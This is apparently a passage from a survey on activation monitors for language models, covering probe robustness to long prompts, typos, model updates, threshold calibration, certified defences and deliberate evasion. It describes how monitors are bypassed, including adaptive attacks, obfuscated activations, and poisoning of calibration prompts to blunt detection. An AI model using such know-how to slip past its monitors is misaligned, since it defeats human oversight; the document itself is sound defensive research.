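A long prompt then offers many chances for a false alarm. If one benign token in a million scores too high, and tokens are independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

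The rolling-means probe is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. In the example, some window contains only harmful tokens, so the score is 4 however long the prompt is.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
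| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

The rolling-means probe solved most of the length problem without any long prompts in its training data. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

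A better way of combining tokens helped much less against the other attacks. The rolling-means probe missed over 40% of the rewritten attacks and about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. The only probe in the table that caught nearly all of both kinds also flagged 44% of the long benign prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text itself, missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.7% of the rewritten ones, which is one reason to pass uncertain cases on to a language model.

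Mahato and Ren (2026) found a similar loss when the kind of disturbance changed. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, they covered part of the camera image given to OpenVLA, a robot model, and trained a probe to recognise the steps just before a failure. The probe's AUROC was 0.972 on failed runs with the covered image, but fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead. The first figure is probably too high, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

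### Typing errors

Typos barely change what a prompt means, so they shouldn't change a monitor's output. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that typos do affect some probes. In three language models, a single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt is vulnerable to typos near the end. David and colleagues trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from 29 public datasets. They then added about three small errors to each prompt, such as a neighbouring key in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not recover the loss, because the errors had also changed the ranking near the top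 of the benign scores. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

Probes that read the whole prompt lost at most 0.5 percentage points to the same errors. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, their losses rose to 3.8 points for an attention probe, 3.9 for MultiMax, and 16.8 for a small neural network whose token scores were averaged.

David and colleagues also found a simple fix for the probe that reads one token. They added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the prompt, read the activation at the end of that text, and then removed the text before the model wrote its answer. With a probe retrained for this position, the loss fell from 12 points to 0.6. Training on prompts with random typing errors reduced it only to 3.7.

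New sources of text hurt the probes' performance far more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested the probes on datasets left out of training, without adding any typos, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design.

### Rounding differences

Activations can change even when the prompt and the model stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, and the size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one setting and tested them under others.

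For probes that read the prompt, the effect was negligible. Accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. Probes that read the model's answer were less consistent, because a rounding difference can change which token the model outputs, and every later token may then differ. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the number of requests per batch had changed the text in a quarter of cases by the twentieth token. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had not.

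These probes classified film reviews and spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work at low false positive rates on harder cases.

Khatri's measurements also suggest that nearest-neighbour regions are more sensitive to these changes. In the same 16-bit format, changing the batch size left an average overlap of 0.95 between a prompt's old and new lists of ten nearest neighbours. Khatri didn't test a nearest-neighbour monitor, and the effect on its alarms could be small, because swapping neighbours at nearly equal distances would hardly change its score.

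### Why a probe can rank well and still fail after an update

A model update changes the weights, which changes the activations for every input. The old probe can still work if the new model keeps roughly the same direction for harmfulness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to predict text. The same probes were then applied unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

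The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the kind of prompt used for training changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation were the only change, the separation between the classes along the old direction would shrink by a factor of cos θ, to 82% of its original size at 35°, which is often enough to keep the ranking nearly intact. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so Tsatsos's conclusion that the probes are reusable doesn't extend to their default threshold.

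The bell curves from the start of this section show how a probe can fail even when it ranks cases as well as before. With those curves, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 95%. If an update moves every score by the same amount, each harmful case keeps its position relative to each benign one, so AUROC stays the same while the operating point changes.

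| Change to every score | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 99.6% |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 75% |

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this on 16 public updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 update-dataset pairs. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the new one. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten pairs and fell by more than half in one. The next table shows some of the results.

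| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | True positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

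In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier differs slightly from the ratio of these rates because it is an average over many random splits. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells. An operator would probably notice the extra false alarms. The change in the last row is more dangerous because the detection rate halved while the monitor raised fewer alarms.

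Eight of the ten large increases came from nine cells where the original model was a base model and both models read plain text. Updates to models that already followed instructions usually did less damage. But Shire and Kim used a different prompt format and different data for most of those updates, so the kind of update may not be the reason for the difference.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model turns each old score s into

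s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the threshold. In the example with the bell curves, a rise of 1 in the mean gives a false positive rate of 9.2%. If the standard deviation also grows from 1 to 1.3, the rate is 15%.

In 63 tests that Shire and Kim preregistered, the formula matched the change in the false positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. A version that allowed only the mean to change matched 73%. Many of these rates had barely changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full formula matched 77% and the simpler one 41%. The formula uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change in the false positive rate but can't predict it before the update exists.

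The same two numbers can also be used to check a monitor after an update. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored benign prompts. This check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2% of those changes. Counting the stored prompts that scored above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate.

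### Repairing the monitor

To repair the monitor, the operator runs about 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the nine cells where Shire and Kim report this repair, the false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of models damaged by fine-tuning, also keeps the probe's weights and moves only the threshold.

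This repair doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the repaired monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble the benign traffic for which the operator chose the threshold, and attackers must not be able to add to them. Ten carefully chosen harmful prompts among the 1,000 stored prompts raised the threshold so much that the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

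Sometimes the ranking fails as well, and a new threshold isn't enough. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that storing a model's weights with fewer bits leaves most probes intact, but fine-tuning often makes them stale. The information is usually still in the activations, but the probe's direction no longer matches it. An engineer can often fix this without labels by running the same inputs through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones.

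Shire and Kim found no stale probes by the same AUROC criteria, even after their own fine-tuning runs. The two studies used different models, data and fine-tuning, and Shire and Kim can't say which of these differences explains the disagreement. When they mapped activations back, AUROC stayed high but the false positive rate often remained far from its target, so an operator who uses this repair still has to check the threshold.

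The purpose of the fine-tuning also mattered. Shire and Kim trained copies of Mistral 7B on general instructions and on examples of safe behaviour. On a logarithmic scale, the safety training moved the probes' false positive rates about five to seven times as far from their target as the general training did. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Making a model safer may therefore disrupt its monitor more than teaching it general skills.

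### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

A probe trained on one model normally doesn't work on a model with a different origin, because the same neuron position represents something different in each. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have activations of the same length.

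Their solution is to describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x), do the same for anchors a₁ to a_k, and compute

R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

The probe's input is this list of k angles. In two dimensions, an activation pointing at 40° with anchors at 10° and 90° becomes the pair (30°, 50°). If another model has the same activations and anchors rotated by 25°, the pair stays the same. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the method works only to the extent that they arrange the same examples in similar ways.

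The engineer moves the probe by running the 300 to 600 anchors through the new model once, without labels. Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes kept, on average, at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the same model. AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 for recognising unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts, and from 0.818 to 0.780 for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem.

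Transfer to model families outside the original group was less reliable. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the mathematics probe reached an AUROC of only 0.524, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. The model's activations therefore contained the relevant information, but the old boundary didn't fit them. The BeaverTails probe reached 0.575 on the same model, but this figure is very uncertain because few of the answers were unsafe. Losses were also larger when measured at a fixed false positive rate of 10% than when measured by AUROC. Anchors can save much of the labelling work, but an operator still needs some labelled cases from the new model to check whether the transfer worked.

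### Which parts need refitting

| Monitor | What can stay | What needs checking or refitting | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-fitted region | The choice of shape | Limits, averages or stored neighbours, and the threshold | Benign inputs |
| Probe | Often the weights, if the new model descends from the old one | The threshold, and the weights if the ranking has suffered | Benign inputs for the threshold, labelled ones for the weights |
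| Rule over concepts | The text of the rule | Every concept detector and its threshold | Examples with and without each concept |
| Physical limit | The limit | The layer that predicts the quantity, and its error allowance | Inputs with measured values |
| Proven region | The required property | The proof, if any layer after the monitored one has changed | None, but the verifier must run again |

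A rule's text stays the same after an update, but each of its detectors can drift separately. Suppose a rule requires two concepts, and an update lowers each detector's true positive rate from 95% to 75%, as in the example where all scores fell by 1. If the detectors' errors are independent, the rule's true positive rate falls from 90% to 56%. The rule would lose over a third of its detections, while looking unchanged to the operator.

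None of these studies tests a benign-fitted region, a probe and a written rule under the same update. Shire and Kim tested only monitors trained on labels, and GAVEL trained new detectors for each model instead of reusing the old ones.

Shire and Kim's measurements suggest that an old benign-fitted region would degrade more than an old probe. After 100 steps of general fine-tuning, the average benign activation in Mistral 7B had moved by 17.5, measured in standard deviations of the individual neurons. Nearly all of this movement was at right angles to the probe's direction, so it had little effect on the probe's scores, and the average false positive rate was no more than 1.44 times its target at every layer.

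A region fitted to benign activations is sensitive to movement in every direction. Suppose it uses the squared distance from the old average, in the same units, and the 4,096 neurons vary independently. The squared distance of benign activations then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. The movement adds 306 to that average, which would raise the false positive rate from 1% to over 80%. Real neurons vary together, so the distances are more spread out and the true increase would probably be smaller. Refitting the region requires only running the stored benign inputs through the new model.

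## How well does each kind of region resist deliberate evasion?

An attacker looks for changes that keep the behaviour harmful and the activation inside the safe region, whereas typing errors, long prompts and model updates change activations without targeting the monitor. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that a determined attacker, or a model trained for the purpose, can evade activation monitors, including OOD detectors. Some probe designs resist evasion better than others, and evasion can also reduce the model's performance, as it did for writing database code.

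The underlying problem is structural. A monitor is sound if no harmful behaviour arises from inside its safe region R. If H is the set of activations from which the network goes on to do harm, soundness means that the two sets don't overlap:

R ∩ H = ∅

Fitting a region to recorded data establishes only that few harmful activations from a similar source will land inside R. Suppose one harmful request in 10,000 produces an activation that does. The monitor then catches 99.99% of such requests, but someone who tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This is how BarrierSteer could stop nearly all familiar attacks while an adaptive attack succeeded in 2% to 53% of attempts. The adaptive attack succeeded in 63% to 76% of attempts against the Safety Polytope. Kramár and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks remained a problem for their Gemini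 probes.

A linear probe limits an activation in only one direction out of thousands, which leaves room for evasion in the others. A box or an ellipsoid around benign activations leaves much less room. But the monitor accepts every activation inside that region, and a model may misuse an ordinary skill without ever leaving it.

A near-perfect test score does little to rule out such gaps. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), activation monitors reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on data like their training data. The paper also tested Latent Guard, a published monitor, on harmful and harmless requests that carried the same disguise. Its miss rate and false positive rate added up to between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model, where random guessing would give 1. The sum for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that reads the text, was 0.50. At a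 matched false positive rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32%.

### What a specified boundary changes

Every input whose activations fall inside a proven region satisfies the property in the proof, even if an attacker chose the input. In the earlier two-neuron example, no activations inside the box can produce an output above 4. An attacker can still cause harms that the property doesn't cover, or show the camera a misleading scene. Nobody has defined harmful text mathematically, so this protection isn't available against most misuse of language models.

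An attacker can evade a sound written rule by exploiting gaps in the concept detectors, which are the probes whose outputs the monitor checks against the rule. If every tax scam contains a threat and a mention of taxes, a rule that forbids the combination covers every tax scam, but the monitor will miss a scam if its probes fail to detect the threat or the mention of taxes. Physical limits have the same weakness, because the monitor checks an exact limit, such as a minimum distance of one metre, against the network's inexact estimate of the distance.

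The form of the rule affects how much a weak detector matters. A rule that requires both "threats" and "taxation" fails if either detector misses, so an attacker has to fool only one of them. Evasion is harder if the defender adds a second detector for the same concept and accepts a signal from either. If an attacker can make each detector miss 20% of the time, independently of the other, both miss only 4% of the time. The second detector also adds false alarms, and it helps less when both detectors learned from similar data and miss the same inputs.

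GAVEL's main tests used conversations written by GPT-4.1, so they don't measure resistance to deliberate evasion. GAVEL proposes sharing rules publicly, which would help defenders find omissions but would also reveal to attackers which concepts the monitor detects.

### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as classifying it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting that someone has tampered with an input is equivalent to classifying the input correctly despite the tampering, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the change.

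The proof concerns a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original input x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From such a detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered input x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
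2. If it rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of x′.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any x′ the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector must have labelled x′ correctly. Error-correcting codes work similarly. If a sender repeats every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but correct only one.

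Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The results for one of these, the original Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, implied at least 81% accuracy on small photographs after changes of up to 10/255 per pixel, when the best classifier known at the time reached 59%. The most likely explanation is that the tests were too weak. Most of the papers used fixed attacks instead of ones adapted to the detector, and later evaluations broke many of the defences completely.

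The theorem doesn't rule out a practical robust detector without a practical robust classifier, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a real network. Tramèr replies that lack of data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than lack of computation, and the construction needs no extra data. The comparison is also less informative for certified defences, where more computation plausibly does help. Even there, the best figures fit the theorem closely, with 39% certified accuracy for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

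The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker on a road sign, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. And rewriting a prompt from scratch isn't a small change to an existing input. For systems that generate text or images, detecting adversarial inputs may be harder than using extra computation to correct the output. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that detection is strictly harder for some generative tasks.

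### Certified margins

A defender can sometimes prove that no small change to an input will alter the monitor's verdict. Suppose a linear probe gives an activation the score w·h + b = 1.2, the boundary is at 0 and ‖w‖ = 0.4. Moving the activation a distance d changes the score by at most 0.4d, so the activation must move at least 1.2/0.4 = 3 to reach the boundary.

To express this as a change in the input, the defender needs the Lipschitz constant L of the layers before the probe, which is the most by which they can magnify a change:

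‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

If L is at most 50, the verdict holds for all input changes up to

|w·h + b| / (L·‖w‖) = 1.2 / (50 × 0.4) = 0.06

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) certified image classifiers with margins of this kind in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the certificate takes only one run of the network once L is known. They also stress that a certified verdict is stable but may be wrong. If the probe has missed an attack with a score of −1.2, the same calculation guarantees that it will miss every version of that attack within 0.06.

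A radius of 0.06 is also small. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 0.06 to a single value, or of about 0.00015 to every value at once, which is a twenty-fifth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

For language models, even L = 50 is optimistically low. The simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers, so 20 layers that each at most double a change give a bound of about a million. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), standard attention has no finite constant that holds for every input, because its bound grows with the size of the input and the length of the text.

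Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified attention and trained transformers with a finite Lipschitz bound. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, too large for any certificate to be useful. That version's real sensitivity is probably far lower, since its activations stayed small in practice, but a guarantee has to use the bound.

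Ordinary text changes can move an activation more than twice as far as the margin of 3 in the example. The smallest average rotation that David and colleagues measured for a typo was 43°, which moves an activation of length 10 by 7.3. The probe's verdict may well stay the same, because most of the movement can be at right angles to w, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certified a small classifier of toxic comments that reads one word vector u_t at a time and updates a running state, x_t = A·x_{t−1} + B·u_t. Small changes to earlier words fade if the matrix A shrinks the state and build up if A enlarges it. When each step multiplies earlier changes by at most 0.999, equal changes to all 64 words add up to at most 62 times the effect of a single change. With a factor of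 1.091, the limit is about 2,900 times.

Training with a penalty that kept the factor below 1 raised the certified share of correctly classified comments from 41% to 59%. These figures are for changes of up to 0.0001 in each number, which are smaller than those a typical typo causes. For changes of up to 0.001, the certified share was 26% with the penalty and 0.3% without it. The certificate covers only this simplified linear model. Thapliyal's full jailbreak detector has no such guarantee and did badly against attackers who adapted to it. A plain linear probe on the same word vectors detected harmful prompts at least as well as the full detector.

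### Certified novelty detection

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) applied interval arithmetic to a detector that uses the network's output confidence. For each unfamiliar training image, they computed an upper bound on the network's confidence in any label after a small change to the pixels, and they trained the network to keep this bound low. The guaranteed AUROC in the table is a proven lower limit on the AUROC under any attack that alters the unfamiliar images within the allowed range. Real attacks may not lower it that far.

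| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Allowed change per pixel | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Photographs in 100 classes | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Photographs in 10 classes | Photographs in 100 other classes | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The guarantee is excellent when the two groups look very different and nearly worthless for telling letters from digits. Even so, the strongest attacks Bitterwolf and colleagues tried on the letters lowered the AUROC only to 0.54. The guaranteed AUROC of 0.42 on photographs is below chance, but a standard detector fell from 0.92 to 0.11 on the same photographs under an actual attack. The classifiers lost little or no accuracy in the two photographic tasks, scoring 96.3% on house numbers and 90.1% on the ten classes.

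A year later, the same three researchers wrote in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) that the existing method was hard to train and significantly limited accuracy. They built a classifier that combines guarantees with high accuracy. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify detection for any network design without extra training.

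"Provably robust" can also describe a guarantee against false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) computes how much each neuron's value could change if a training input changed by at most Δ, then widens the box or the set of on/off patterns to include all those values. No input within Δ of a training example can then raise an alarm. On a laboratory race track, this cut the false positive rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected darkness, ice and construction sites about as often as before.

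Cheng calls a monitor sound if an alarm proves that no training input is close. This is different from requiring that R ∩ H = ∅, which can only become harder to satisfy as the region widens, because a wider region gives an attacker more room.

### Secret directions and moving probes

Another defence makes the boundary hard to predict. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to generate a random direction in activation space, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards this direction in harmful answers and away from it in benign ones. The direction is chosen a priori, but labelled examples determine which answers the model associates with it.

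Against attackers who knew the method but not the key, the monitor missed 37% of harmful answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Two models that read the text missed 79% and 85%, and an ordinary probe trained on the same data missed 93%. An attacker can find nearly the same direction as an ordinary probe by training a similar one, but is unlikely to guess the random direction set by the key, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

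The monitor still missed 34% to 68% of harmful answers from attacks that weren't adapted to it, and the fine-tuning lowered scores on standard tests by up to 2.2 percentage points. Aremu and colleagues also assume that attackers can't query the monitor. The operator has to protect both the key and the benign prompts used to set the threshold.

A defender can also use probes to make the model itself harder to misuse. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training a model against continuously refitted probes made it more resistant to two kinds of attack that did not appear in training. This worked with both a single linear probe and a 16-facet polytope. Refitting probably matters because a model trained against a fixed probe can move the same information to a direction the probe doesn't detect.

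### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most extensive human testing of a probe-based defence comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues built their two-stage system to stop requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score combines the probe's output with that of the second classifier, which reads the text:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

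The errors of the probe and the second stage are more independent than those of two text classifiers, which is probably why the combination works better than either alone. An attack that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, and this is the cascade's weak point. But because an alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, the operator can make the probe much more sensitive than if it refused requests by itself.

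Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
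| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the system with the probe, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The probe clearly saves computation, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the two text classifiers' rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.

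The results also depend on who attacks. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

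## What do false alarms cost, and how should the threshold be set?

Most people whose requests pass through a monitor aren't attackers, so ordinary use offers far more chances for a false alarm than attacks offer for a true one. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 harmful requests and flags 9,999 benign ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful,

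Pr(harmful | alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Perfect detection would hardly help, raising the share of correct alarms from 0.9% to 1.0%. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more.

| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
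| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999) introduced this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be true. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention at that rate, even with enough time to investigate every alarm, and noted that burglars prefer to defeat alarm systems in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards careless.

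Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, and nobody knows precisely what share of chatbot requests are harmful. But the conclusion holds whenever harm is rare. Cunningham and colleagues' system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If 100 of those million requests were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

### Alarms add up over a task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor that checks each step has a new chance of a false alarm every time. If the false positive rate per step is p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

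1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-step task, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

Real errors are rarely independent. As Gao points out, an error rate of p per step only limits the rate for a task of n steps to between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). The lower limit applies if the monitor errs on all the steps of a task or on none of them, and the upper limit if it never errs twice in the same task. An operator who measures only individual steps therefore can't tell how many tasks the monitor will interrupt. The operator can instead take the highest score in each benign task and set the threshold from those maxima, so that each task counts as one case.

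### How many benign cases does a threshold need?

An operator who wants a false positive rate of at most α needs enough benign cases to estimate it. The most cautious threshold that the data can support is the highest score among m benign cases. This threshold is too low only if all m scores happened to fall below the level that a share α of benign cases exceeds. Each case falls below that level with probability 1 − α, so for independent cases the chance of this bad luck is (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring it to be at most δ gives

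m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.05, the result is 58.4, so the operator needs 59 independent benign cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. The minimum is 29 cases for a rate of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. In the example with a million requests, half the alarms are correct when the false positive rate is about 0.009%, and certifying that rate would take about 33,000 cases.

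Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. The formula covers only false alarms, so a threshold that passes may catch nothing. With more cases than the minimum, the operator can use a lower threshold and catch more. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the operator can set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 benign cases, or at the twelfth-highest with 372.

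### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied these rules to monitors in four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests. In LASR, it had to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request, before the model generated any text. In AgentDojo, it had to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, it had to predict whether a web-browsing agent would fail at its task.

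Gao set the thresholds on separate benign cases to keep false positives within limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, and then measured both rates on test data. The monitors in the top two rows of the table combine activations with text.

| Monitor | AUROC | 5% limit: false / true positive rate | 10% limit: false / true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
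| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo, last token's activation | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor that caught nothing at the 5% setting has an AUROC of 0.922, but that figure measures how well it ranks single attempts, while the rates in that row are for cases of ten attempts each. A case produces a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold, and the monitor catches the case if any of its unsafe attempts does.

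This definition of a case strongly affects how many unsafe cases a monitor catches. When Gao used only one attempt per case and reset the threshold, a monitor that read only the text caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting. With ten attempts, it caught 5%. The one-attempt figure is rough because it comes from 14 unsafe cases, but the direction of the difference makes sense. Ten safe attempts are more likely than one to include an unusually high score, so the threshold has to be higher.

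On Models Under Pressure, Gao had only 69 benign cases for setting the threshold. On average, 1 in 70 new benign cases (1.4%) will score higher than all 69, so the monitor used much less of its 5% false-alarm allowance than it could have with more data. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

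On AgentDojo there were enough calibration cases, but they didn't resemble the test cases closely enough, so more data from the same source would not have helped. At the 10% setting, the monitor that read the last token's activation raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases (18.7%), and the text monitor and the combined monitor each did so in 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

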